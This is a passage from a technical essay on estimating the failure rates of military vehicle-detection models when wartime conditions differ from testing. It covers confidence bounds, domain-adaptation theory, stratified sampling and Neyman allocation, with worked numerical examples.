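Since nobody knows the wartime proportions, some testers prefer to aim for coverage of the conditions that might occur. It is easier to agree that a war might involve snow than to agree on how much. Coverage also requires far fewer images when some conditions are rare. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100 with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 images without a failure. If snow makes up 1% of use, a test that matches the wartime proportions needs about 29,900 images to include 299 of snow. A test with 299 images of each of five conditions, including snow, needs only 1,495.

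Looking for missing combinations also helps testers find hard cases. Of 10,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, only 161 contained a combination absent from the training data. The classifier classified 81% of these correctly, compared with 96% of the others. A random sample of 100 digits would have included one or two of them, too few to reveal the weakness.

The objection to coverage is that, like an operational design domain, it gives no failure rate by itself. At 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of the digits with familiar combinations right and 18% of the rest. Its accuracy on the whole collection, which has 8,317 familiar digits and 1,683 others, is 44%, but a tester who picked equal numbers of each would measure about 34%.

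A coverage score also measures only whether a combination is present. A dataset with one image of a tank in snow at night scores the same on that combination as a dataset with 1,000 such images, even if the detector failed on the single image.

Testers can collect enough images of each condition to report a failure rate for each, and planners can then weight those rates by the mix of conditions they expect.

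## Why a confidence bound does not carry over to a new distribution

Suppose a vehicle detector fails on 3% of images of open ground and 13% of images of woodland. If woodland makes up 10% of the test images, the failure probability under the test profile is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 4%. If woodland makes up 30% of the images in a war, the failure probability there is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 13% = 6%. A confidence bound from the test puts a limit on the 4% figure. The argument that it puts no limit on the 6% figure goes as follows:

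1. The bound limits the failure probability under the profile from which the testers drew the demands.
2. The wartime failure probability is the sum Σ P(x) · F(x) with the wartime profile as P. Even if the component, and so F, stays the same, the sum is a different quantity.
3. The test results show F only for the images in the test. They contain nothing about the wartime P, and nothing direct about F on kinds of image that the test left out.
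4. The bound therefore limits the wartime figure only if some further evidence ties the two profiles together.

An engineer might object to step 3 because a test result can be evidence about inputs outside the test. In conventional software, reading the code can show that two inputs follow the same path, so a pass on one is good evidence about the other. Nobody can read a detector with hundreds of millions of fitted parameters this way.

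Even for conventional software, a single combination of inputs can make the inference fail. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's operating records don't include that combination, since nobody regards maintenance as normal use. A customer then installs the software in a place where the combination occasionally occurs, and the software fails each time, although all the other inputs are distributed as they were in the records. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the inference requires the two input distributions to be identical, not just similar.

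That is stricter than mathematically necessary. If the new input makes up 1 in 10,000 demands and everything else stays the same, the failure probability can rise by at most about 1 in 10,000. Such a rise hardly matters for a detector that fails on 4% of images. But in war, far more than 1 in 10,000 images may be different.

IEC 61508 also requires the test and operational distributions to be equal. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the condition: "Test data distribution equal to distribution for demands during on-line operation." Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, take the condition to mean that each class of demand must be tested in proportion to its frequency in use, and that the bound is unusable if the profiles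 differ. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same rule to each test case, which must be as probable in the test as in real operation.

Another clause in the standard's annex calls for test data spread uniformly over all possible inputs. Testers of an image recogniser can't use it, because images drawn uniformly from all possible arrangements of pixels look like television static.

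The second edition of the standard, from 2010, is still in force. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, voting on the third edition of this part closed on 13 November 2026, and the new text revises the annex. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. IEC 61508 is a civilian standard, but the condition follows from the mathematics, so it applies equally to weapons.

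### Sampling error and profile error

The difference between the failure rate that testers measure and the failure probability in the war has two parts:

measured rate − wartime p = (measured rate − test p) + (test p − wartime p)

The first bracket is the sampling error, which comes from the random selection of test images. It shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so four times as many halve it. The second bracket is the profile error, which does not depend on the number of images.

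For the detector with a failure probability of 4% in testing and 6% in the war, suppose that exactly 4% of the test images fail:

| Test images | Failures | 95% upper bound | Wartime failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 6.4% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 120 | 4.6% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 4.2% | 6% |
| 300,000 | 12,000 | 4.1% | 6% |

The bound from 300 images lies above the wartime figure only because it is so imprecise. The bounds from larger tests approach 4%, which is correct for the test profile but not for the war. A commander who saw only the bounds would put the most trust in the one from the largest test.

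Raising the confidence level doesn't help much either. At 99.9% confidence, the 3,000 images give a bound of 5.2%, which is still too low. A higher confidence level allows for worse luck in drawing the test images, but not for drawing them from the wrong profile.

The typical sampling error falls below the profile error of 2 percentage points after about 100 images. Beyond that, the programme would usually learn more about wartime performance by finding out how much woodland to expect than by collecting more images in the old proportions.

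### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can change the mix of conditions, the mix of classes, or the right answer for a given image. Testers can correct for some of these changes without new data, but not for others.

**The mix of conditions can change** while the detector's failure rate in each condition stays the same. The extra woodland is one example. Another is the winter campaign in an earlier section, which had 20 times as much snow as the invented detector's test. Statisticians use the term "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input unchanged.

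The mix of classes can change. When an enemy has lost or hidden most of its tanks, a smaller share of the objects a drone sees are military. The detector may still miss the same fraction of tanks and raise false alarms on the same fraction of cars, but most of its alarms can become false, as in the earlier example of a detector moved from a test range to a town.

The correct answer for a given input can change. Suppose a detector correctly labels one type of civilian truck as civilian 98% of the time, and the enemy then starts to carry rocket launchers under tarpaulins on 30% of these trucks. The pictures look the same, so the detector still labels 98% of the trucks civilian, and its failure rate on this type rises from 2% to 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 31%.

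Reweighting means recalculating the overall failure rate from the rate in each condition or class, using the shares expected in the war. It can repair some of these changes:

| What changes | What must stay the same | Can reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of conditions | Failure rate within each condition | Yes, if testers tried every condition and know the new shares |
| Mix of classes | Failure rate within each class | Yes, if planners know the new shares |
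| Correct answer for the same image | Nothing that testers can use | No, because the old labels are now wrong |

The share of each class of input in the new distribution is hard to know. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting the test results for each class to match a modelled distribution of conditions, but concedes that modelling such a distribution seems impossible at first sight.

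Real events don't always fit into one row. A single winter offensive might bring more snow, a higher share of armour and captured tanks now used by the other side. If trucks carry their launchers in plain view, they look different, and the war includes a condition that the test didn't. Reweighting fails there too, because the test gives no failure rate for that condition. A condition can also keep its name while its contents change, as in the earlier example of white nets over vehicles in snow.

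### The Ben-David bound

Perhaps a theorem could take the failure rate in testing and some measure of how far the war's images differ from the test's, and return a limit on the failure rate in the war. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + d/2 + λ

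A domain here is a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the correct answers. The theorem also involves a family of classifiers, all those the training method could have produced.

- To find d, take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree in the old domain and in the new one. The largest change in this rate, over all possible pairs, is d/2. Since nobody has to know which classifier is right, unlabelled images are enough to estimate it.
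- To find λ, take the one classifier in the family that does best on both domains together, and add up its error rates in the two. Nobody can work out λ without correct answers from the new domain.

The proof compares the fielded detector with the compromise, the classifier with the lowest total error rate across the test and the war. The detector's error rate in the war is at most the compromise's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher in the war than in the test, where it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, with λ as the compromise's total error rate across the test and the war. If a detector has a 4% error rate in testing, d/2 is 10 percentage points and λ is 3%, its error rate in the war is at most 17%.

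The trucks with hidden launchers show why λ matters. They look the same in the test and in the war, so d is zero. The best compromise is to call every such truck civilian, which is always right in the test and wrong 30% of the time in the war, so λ is 30%. For this type of truck, the bound is 2% + 0 + 30% = 32%, just above the actual error rate of 31%. Only λ accounts for the deterioration, and nobody can measure λ from the images alone.

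Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct answers to differ little between domains in practice. That is reasonable for their example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, because people mostly agree about what spam is, but in war an enemy has good reason to make the answers differ.

So the theorem does not support the common argument that a test result must carry over if images from the new theatre look like the test images. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers results that rule out this argument more directly. Even if the correct answers stay the same, a classifier trained on the old domain can be wrong more than half of the time on the new one when only d or only λ is small, so both need to be small.

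A developer can't easily make both λ and d small by choosing a different family of classifiers. A more flexible family is more likely to contain a classifier that does well in both domains, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, which raises d.

The theorem is almost useless for calculating numerical bounds for modern detectors. Its full form includes an allowance for estimating d from a limited number of images, which grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. For a VC dimension of 1,000, which is tiny by today's standards, and 100,000 images from each domain, the allowance at 95% confidence is nearly 200 percentage points. Since no error rate exceeds 100%, the theorem then guarantees nothing. It is still useful for showing which facts a guarantee would need.

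The experimental evidence on radar images also gives little reason to rely on similarity. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured, for each of 50 trained models, the share of images in each test set that counted as "in-distribution" based on their distance from the model's nearest training examples. On the MSTAR vehicles, the correlation between this share and accuracy was only 0.30 to 0.36, which accounts for at most about 13% of the differences in accuracy. On the other sets of radar images, the relationship was not statistically significant.

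### Whether a safety margin would be enough

Testers could allow for uncertainty by building in a margin, as engineers do. If the army can tolerate 1 failure in 100, for example, the developer would have to show at most 1 in 1,000 in testing.

The margin needed depends on how much the mix of conditions can change. If the failure rate within each condition stays the same and no condition is more than k times as common in the war as in the test, the wartime failure probability is at most k times the one in testing. In the woodland example, woodland became three times as common and the failure probability rose by half, well within the threefold limit. For the invented detector, snow became 20 times as common, so a tenfold margin would not be enough for a guarantee.

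Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which the margin needed to cover an error in the profile is much larger than most people would guess. A system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which supports a bound of about 1 failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The tests fall into five classes, and the rarest has only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in use, the profile was wrong by ten percentage points, and the bound becomes about 40 times higher, at 40 in 1,000. This is because six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 39% in the class, and 10.2% of 39% is about 4%.

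To justify a tenfold margin, one has to know that no condition will be more than ten times as common in wartime as in the test. The margin was supposed to make such knowledge of the wartime profile unnecessary. No finite factor bounds the increase in a wartime condition that the test left out. If the correct answers change, as with the trucks, no limit on how common each condition becomes will help.

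A bridge designer can justify a margin from records of loads and of how steel behaves under them. The closest equivalent for a detector would be a long record of how much failure rates have risen when similar detectors moved to new places. In the California aircraft experiment, the error rate rose about sevenfold from one half of the state to the other, so a fivefold margin would have been too small even in peacetime.

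### Accuracy on the line

Detectors that do better in familiar conditions often do better in unfamiliar ones. If the relationship is regular enough, one could still predict a detector's performance in unfamiliar conditions from its test results.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made the strongest case that a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy under changed conditions. They trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on data like its training data and on data from changed conditions. They plotted the two scores against each other, on axes stretched to show small differences near 100%, and the points often lay close to a straight line. The study's closest match to military reconnaissance is its set of satellite images. The models learned from images taken between 2002 and 2013, and the changed conditions were images from 2016 to 2018,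 scored on the region of the world where each model did worst. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models.

When detectors' accuracy in new conditions follows a straight line against their test accuracy, test scores are good evidence for choosing between two detectors but much weaker evidence of how often the chosen one will fail. Accuracy is usually lower in the new conditions, and Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the line does not give a model's actual accuracy there without labelled data from those conditions.

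If the slope were known, the line would also count against a fixed safety margin. Miller and colleagues illustrate their theory with a line whose slope is 0.7 on the stretched axes. Converting it back to failure rates gives:

| Failure rate in testing | Failure rate in new conditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |

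The better a detector does in testing, the larger the factor by which its failure rate grows.

The pattern also had exceptions from the start. Models that recognised tumours with 95% accuracy in slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. When the researchers added plain random noise to photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Their theory also implies that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change.

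Later work has looked at when the relationship reverses, so that models with better test scores perform worse elsewhere. This usually happens because models learn a shortcut. Suppose the training photographs show tanks mostly on muddy ranges and civilian cars mostly on tarmac. Among detectors trained on them, those that rely most on mud as a sign of a tank will score highest on test photographs from the same ranges and lowest in a war fought in towns. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

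So the relationship may look dependable partly because of the data used to test it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions under which a change of setting exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line, which suggests that those datasets do not contain the harmful kind of change. They recommend building better datasets from natural upheavals such as a pandemic, and a war would be another such upheaval.

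Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the line can also hide reversals within a dataset. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task, then searched the data from new conditions for the largest subset on which better models, judged by the ordinary test, did worse. These are some of their results:

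| Data from new conditions | Total items | Largest subset with a reversed relationship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

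For the X-rays, the correlation between the two scores was 0.86 over the whole collection and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000.

A program told to search for the worst subset is bound to find something, so the researchers selected the subset with one group of models and checked it on others. Random subsets kept the positive relationship, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no relationship, so the selected subsets were not just collections of hard images. The selected images also differed from the rest in recognisable ways. In the wildlife data, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the rest had bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. A war fought largely at night, against vehicles under trees, could produce mostly images like the selected ones.

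In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen describes a tendency to assume that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, and argues that models in some critical situations need more protection against shortcuts. The evidence from Miller and colleagues is mixed. Models first trained on a large general collection of photographs were more accurate on satellite images in both old and new conditions, but the same line related accuracy in the two conditions for these models and the others. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line.

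Success in one new setting also does not show that a model will work in the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models on several unfamiliar test sets for related tasks. After controlling for performance on familiar data, it found no clear relationship between a model's results on one unfamiliar set and its results on another. That evidence concerns text, but a vehicle detector that works in Norwegian snow might likewise fail in desert dust.

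To train a suspected shortcut out of a model, developers need examples that break the pattern, such as tanks on tarmac, and these are rare by definition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for doing this. In all but one of its datasets, the data used to choose between versions of a model had only two examples from each rare group, so a model could get both right by chance. Scores on those data significantly overestimated how well the corrected models did in the final test, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of version.

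## Testing by operating condition and weighting the results

If testers report a failure rate for each operating condition, analysts can reweight the results to estimate the wartime failure rate, even if the test had the wrong mix of conditions. The conditions serve as strata, the classes into which testers divide all demands on the system, and each stratum's weight is the share of wartime demands that planners expect to fall in it. Pollsters do much the same when they have interviewed too few young people and give each young person's answers more weight.

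### The estimate and its uncertainty

Suppose the component failed on fᵢ of the nᵢ test images in stratum i, which has weight wᵢ. The estimate is

estimated failure probability = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ / nᵢ

Its variance measures how much the estimate would move around if the testers repeated the whole test with fresh images:

variance = Σ wᵢ² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

Here pᵢ is the true failure probability in stratum i. Testers don't know it, so they use the measured rate instead. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

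The invented detector failed on 75 of its 3,000 test images, and the failures were spread unevenly:

| Condition | Test images | Failures | Failure rate | Wartime weight | Adds to wartime rate (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Night | 750 | 15 | 2% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Desert | 450 | 9 | 2% | 5% | 0.1 | under 0.1% |
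| Urban | 270 | 27 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 4.5% |
| Snow | 30 | 9 | 30% | 20% | 6.0 | 94.7% |

The raw failure rate is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9% to 3.1%. With the wartime weights, the estimate is 8.9%, with an interval of about 5.5% to 12.3%. Weighting the same 3,000 images raises the standard error from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and nearly all of the weighted standard error comes from the 30 images of snow.

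Even the wider interval is somewhat optimistic, because adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is crude for 9 failures in 30. An exact method gives a failure rate in snow of 15% to 49%, and that range alone would put the overall figure anywhere from 5.8% to 12.8%. If all the snow images came from one flight and were worth only about eight independent ones, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the interval 2.4% to 15.4%. The formula also fails for a stratum without failures. If the detector had passed all 30 snow images, the formula would have given snow a variance of zero, although 30 images without a failure only support a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate.

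The separate rates are useful even to someone who doubts the weights. A commander planning a summer campaign with 45% clear days, 30% night, 5% desert and 20% towns can use the same table to calculate a failure rate of about 3.2%. A commander who expects snow can decide not to rely on the detector in those conditions.

### Choosing the strata

Stratifying makes an estimate more precise only when failure rates differ between strata. If testers could draw 3,000 images at random from the war itself, the standard error would be 0.52 points. If they instead fixed the number from each stratum in proportion to its weight, it would be 0.48 points, so they could match the precision of random sampling with about 15% fewer images. The reduction is small even though the detector fails 30 times as often in snow as on a clear day. A larger reduction would require strata that nearly separate successes from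 failures.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) advise forming strata from predictions of which images the model will get right, such as its own confidence scores, and expect more strata to give more precision. They start with a large collection of unlabelled images, so they can count exactly how many are in each stratum. Military planners have to forecast those counts. They can reason about how much snow to expect, but nobody can forecast what share of wartime images will get a confidence score between 0.6 and 0.7.

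Strata for a war have to be conditions that planners can forecast, and only a limited number of them are useful. Four terrains, four seasons, day and night, three distances and three sensors make 288 strata. A test set of 3,000 images would have about ten images per stratum, and even if the model made no errors on those ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 26%. Planners would also have to supply 288 weights, most of which would be guesses.

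An empty stratum is worse than a small one because the estimator has no failure rate for it. Dropping the stratum and rescaling the other weights assumes that the detector fails there as often as it does elsewhere. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, merged very small strata with the neighbour whose typical model score was closest. Merging stabilises the estimate, but if testers merged snow with clear day, they would hide the result that matters most here. For a detector, it might be better to report a few broad strata and use the finer conditions only as a checklist when collecting images within each.

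### Where to spend 3,000 images

Testers who can choose their images in advance have three common rules for sharing them out. They can give every stratum the same number, or match the wartime weights. The third rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the variance by making each nᵢ proportional to

wᵢ · √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

so a stratum gets more images if it is common in the war or if its results are hard to predict. For the invented detector the rules give:

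| Allocation | Clear day | Night | Desert | Urban | Snow | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' test | 1,500 | 750 | 450 | 270 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Equal | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0.49 |
| In proportion to wartime weights | 900 | 750 | 150 | 600 | 600 | 0.48 |
| Neyman | 401 | 470 | 94 | 805 | 1,230 | 0.41 |

Neyman's rule cuts the standard error to about a quarter of its original size, but the simpler rules do nearly as well, because most of the gain comes from including enough snow images. Developers who have already run the original test can add 570 snow images to the existing 3,000, which would bring the standard error down to about 0.55 points.

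One more image in stratum i reduces the variance by wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)). In the developers' test, one more snow image would have reduced the variance about 23,000 times as much as one more clear-day image. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that always taking the next image from the stratum where it would reduce the variance most gives the best possible allocation for any total number of images.

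Snow images may also cost more. If an image in stratum i costs cᵢ, the best nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / √cᵢ. Suppose a snow image costs four times as much as any other, and the budget would buy 3,000 ordinary images. The testers should then spend more than half of the money on snow, buying about 436 snow images and 1,255 others, for a standard error of 0.58 points.

Neyman's rule requires testers to know the failure rates before they run the test that measures them. For that reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring a fielded model. Testers can estimate the rates with a small pilot test, but the results can be misleading. If the true failure rate on urban images is 10%, a pilot with ten of them has a 35% chance of producing no failures. The estimated variance would then be zero, and testers following the rule would test no more urban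 images, even though these make up a fifth of wartime images.

Morikawa and colleagues tested allocation methods on an artificial population with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. They compared each method's mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, with that of the ideal allocation based on the true rates. Equal allocation had 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal's error. Applying Neyman's rule to pilot results gave up to 38 times the ideal's error, and repeatedly choosing the stratum with the largest estimated gain gave up to 79 times. Their own method allows for uncertainty by drawing a plausible variance for each stratum at random, given the results so far, before choosing where to take the next image. Its error stayed within about 15% of the ideal, but it needs the result for each image before it picks the next, which is easier when labelling stored images than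 during a field trial.

Neyman's rule also depends on the weights, which may be wrong. The Neyman allocation above includes only 94 desert images. In a war with 60% desert and 10% of each other condition, its standard error would be 0.89 points, against 0.42 for the equal allocation. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising a single average can leave too few samples in small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number for every stratum. The case for equal or nearly equal shares in a military test is strong, because they lose little precision if the forecast is right and protect the estimate if it is wrong.

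### Effective sample size and importance weighting

Reweighting is the same as counting some images more than others. In the developers' test, snow makes up 1% of the images but 20% of the war, so each snow image counts as 20. An urban image counts as 2.2, a night image as 1, a clear-day image as 0.6 and a desert image as a third. A rough measure of the price is the effective sample size, where rⱼ is the weight of image j:

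effective sample size = (Σ rⱼ)² / Σ rⱼ²

Weighting the images unequally reduces this test's effective sample size from 3,000 to about 610. Frames that resemble each other cause a separate reduction, and both can occur in the same test.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide to lost precision, because it ignores where the failures are. The actual standard error of 1.7 points is what about 270 images drawn at random from the war would give, because the heavily weighted images also have the least predictable results. The Neyman allocation gives a smaller error than the equal allocation, even though its effective sample size is smaller (about 2,140 compared with about 2,550).

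Strata cut a smooth quantity such as distance into steps. Importance weighting does without the steps by giving each image its own weight, the density ratio

r(x) = P(x) in the war / P(x) in the test

and the estimate is the average of r(x) · F(x) over the test images, where F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector's test images are spread evenly over distances up to 4 km, while in the war the number of images rises in proportion to distance. The ratio is then half the distance in kilometres, so an image taken at 1 km counts as half and one at 4 km as two. If the failure rate is 2.5% for each kilometre, the test rate is 5% and the wartime rate 6.7%. The effective sample size is 2,250 out of 3,000.

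For whole images, testers can weight each result by the ratio of the image's probability in the field to its probability in the test set. They can estimate this ratio with a classifier trained to tell test images from field images. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of each and puts the odds at nine to one that an image came from the field, the ratio for that image is about 9. An irrelevant difference, such as a timestamp, can produce enormous weights. The classifier also needs field images to train on, and nobody has those before the war. At that stage, strata that planners can name and argue about are safer, even if they are coarser.

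Importance weighting, like reweighting by strata, cannot make up for images that the test lacks. For example, the test may have stopped at 4 km while wartime distances extend to 6 km.

### Designed experiments

US operational testers often choose their test conditions deliberately. In a designed experiment, they identify the factors likely to affect the result, pick a few levels of each and run a planned set of combinations so that they can separate the effects afterwards. DOT&E issued guidance on using this method in operational testing in October 2010. In its model wording for test plans, DOT&E asks for goals, metrics, factors and their levels, a way of varying them, and enough tests to have a good chance of detecting effects that matter. In its guidebook, DOT&E (2017) also asks for a table of conditions showing how strongly each is expected to affect performance and whether the testers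 will control it, hold it constant or let it vary.

DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* includes a worked example of testing a precision-guided weapon. The testers fly 60 runs with the weapon attached to the aircraft and vary several factors, including the height of the sun at five levels. They release the weapon in only four live-fire flights. They then use regression, which fits an equation relating the factors to the miss distance, and compare the overall average miss with the requirement. That average depends on the mix of the 60 runs. If the testers split the runs evenly over the five sun heights, each height gets a fifth of the weight, however often it occurs in the theatre. They can correct this by weighting the regression's prediction for each condition by how often they expect that condition to occur there.

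Regression is useful because it can estimate failure rates for untested conditions. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of images on clear days, 2% on clear nights and 30% on snowy days, and nobody has tested it on a snowy night. Logistic regression, the usual choice for pass-or-fail results, works with odds. Night roughly doubles the odds of failure in clear weather, so the simplest form of the model doubles them in snow too, which gives a predicted failure rate of 46%. This is better than having no estimate, but it assumes that darkness raises the odds by the same factor in snow as in clear weather, which only tests on snowy nights can check.

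The Department of Defense raised a more basic objection to designed experiments in its February 2025 guidebook. Testers have to interpolate between the points they tested, which is safe if the response is continuous and the scatter at those points gives a fair idea of the errors in between. Learned components do not always behave that way, so the method tends to overstate their predictability and miss their worst failures. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, so they can add test points there. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a detector will suddenly fail.

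Suppose a detector fails on 2% of images, except when the sun is between 38° and 42° above the horizon, where shadows on the vehicles make it fail on all of them. Testers who fly with the sun at 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75° will measure a 2% failure rate every time, and an equation fitted to their results will wrongly predict 2% at 40°.

Estimating an average, however, does not require interpolation. If the same testers had drawn sun heights at random between 10° and 80°, about one image in 17 would have fallen in the bad band, and the measured rate would have been near 7.6%, the correct average over that range. The stratified estimate likewise needs a random sample within each stratum but not a smooth response. The Department also accepts that designed experiments may still be suitable for estimating average performance. Testers can therefore fix the factors that planners will weight, such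 as snow, and let the others vary at random within each fixed condition.

To find the worst cases, the Department suggests a search in which each test's result determines the next test. Such a search might vary the sun's height, the viewing angle and the background in a simulator until the detector fails, then test similar conditions. Existing tools require an accredited simulator, and that requirement is hard to meet for snow, smoke or camouflage. Mathematical analysis of the trained model can sometimes also set a limit on its worst error.

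Failures found by a search, like those from any hand-picked cases, do not belong in the weighted estimate, but testers can use them to define a new stratum. If the search finds failures when the sun is around 40° above the horizon, testers can collect random images in that band, measure the failure rate and ask planners how often the sun will be at that height.

### How many tests the methods save

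Most of the evidence for these methods comes from a different problem, in which there are plenty of inputs from actual use but checking the outputs takes a lot of work. In *Estimation of Software Reliability by Stratified Sampling*, Podgurski, Masri and colleagues (1999) automatically grouped recorded runs of conventional programs by which parts of the code each run had used, then checked a sample from each group by hand. Their experiments suggested that this could significantly reduce the work needed to estimate reliability.

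For learned components, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined stratified sampling with oversampling of likely errors. Within each stratum, their method picks inputs more often when the classifier seems unsure, then gives those inputs less weight to correct for the oversampling. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier made errors on about 1%, 100 labels gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones. Random sampling is imprecise there because 100 random labels include only one error on average.

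Their other results were weaker. On credit-default records with 500 labels, the gain was a factor of 1.4. On breast-cancer data with 50 labels, the tilt alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata produced a gain of a factor of 1.65. On another set of digits, the tilt did better without strata. Testers cannot tell beforehand which of these results to expect, because that depends on how well the classifier's uncertainty matches its errors.

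Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether such methods, which researchers had developed mostly on images, also work for models that analyse computer code. They compared 13 ways of choosing test cases on 17 models. Several of the earlier methods did not consistently beat simple random sampling. These are some results for models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Apart from the random sample, all the methods used the same score of how unusual an input looks to the model:

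| Way of choosing 200 test cases | Typical error in estimated accuracy (points) | Typical number of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2.5 | 41 |
| KCenterHT (strata spread widely over the score) | 2.1 | 40 |
| DeepEST (adaptive search for likely failures) | 5.6 | 88 |
| RHC sampling (prefers high scores) | 9.4 | 97 |

KCenterHT's gain is equivalent to having about 280 random tests instead of 200, which is useful but far short of the ninefold saving on digits. DeepEST and RHC sampling found more than twice as many failures as the random sample but gave much worse estimates. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), which introduced DeepEST, had suggested that the same test could find many failures and estimate accuracy more precisely, but for these models a tester has to choose between the two. *DeepSample* (2024), a later comparison on other neural networks, pursued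 both aims with five new sampling techniques.

Fogliato and colleagues found a similar spread with a general-purpose image classifier. Depending on the dataset, stratified sampling either didn't reduce the number of labels needed or cut it to about a fifth or a tenth. Neyman's rule sometimes did worse than random sampling when the classifier's confidence scores poorly predicted its errors. They advise caution with the rule when the test data may differ from the training data, as in military use.

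An army preparing for a war can expect smaller savings than any of these figures. In these experiments, the researchers could sample from the whole population whose error rate they wanted to know, and they saved labelling work. For a vehicle detector, the main expense may be bringing a tank and a drone to a snowfield in January to collect the images. The savings should be more relevant after fielding, when thousands of images arrive and analysts have time to check only a few.

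### Behaviour within a stratum

All of these corrections are valid only if the component fails as often within each stratum in the war as it did in the test. Ehrenberger's *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile* states this condition for conventional software. He treats each path through the code as a stratum and requires the inputs on each path to have about the same distribution in the old use and the new. Where they don't, he tells engineers to divide the path further. But he thinks the requirements are so demanding that the effort will be worthwhile only for safety applications.

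Testers cannot use execution paths as strata for a neural network, because it carries out nearly the same operations on every image. They have to use conditions such as snow, and these human labels may not group together images that are alike to the detector.

If the wartime failure rate in snow is 50% rather than 30%, because the snow is deeper or the enemy paints its vehicles white, the overall rate is 12.9%, which is above the upper limit of 12.3% from the developers' test. The Neyman allocation would miss the true rate by more, because with 1,230 snow images its interval would be about 8.1% to 9.7%.

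Testers can compare sites within a stratum to check whether conditions there differ enough to affect the result. Suppose the 30 snow images came from three sites with ten images each, and the detector failed on one image at the first site, two at the second and six at the third. Chance alone would not often produce so wide a spread, so something that differs between the sites, perhaps the depth of the snow or the type of vehicle, is probably affecting the result. If the testers can identify it, they can split the stratum and ask for a weight for each part. Otherwise they should treat the sites as the sample, which gives them only three observations of how the detector performs in snow, however many images they took at each site.

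## Bounds when the wartime profile is wrong or unknown

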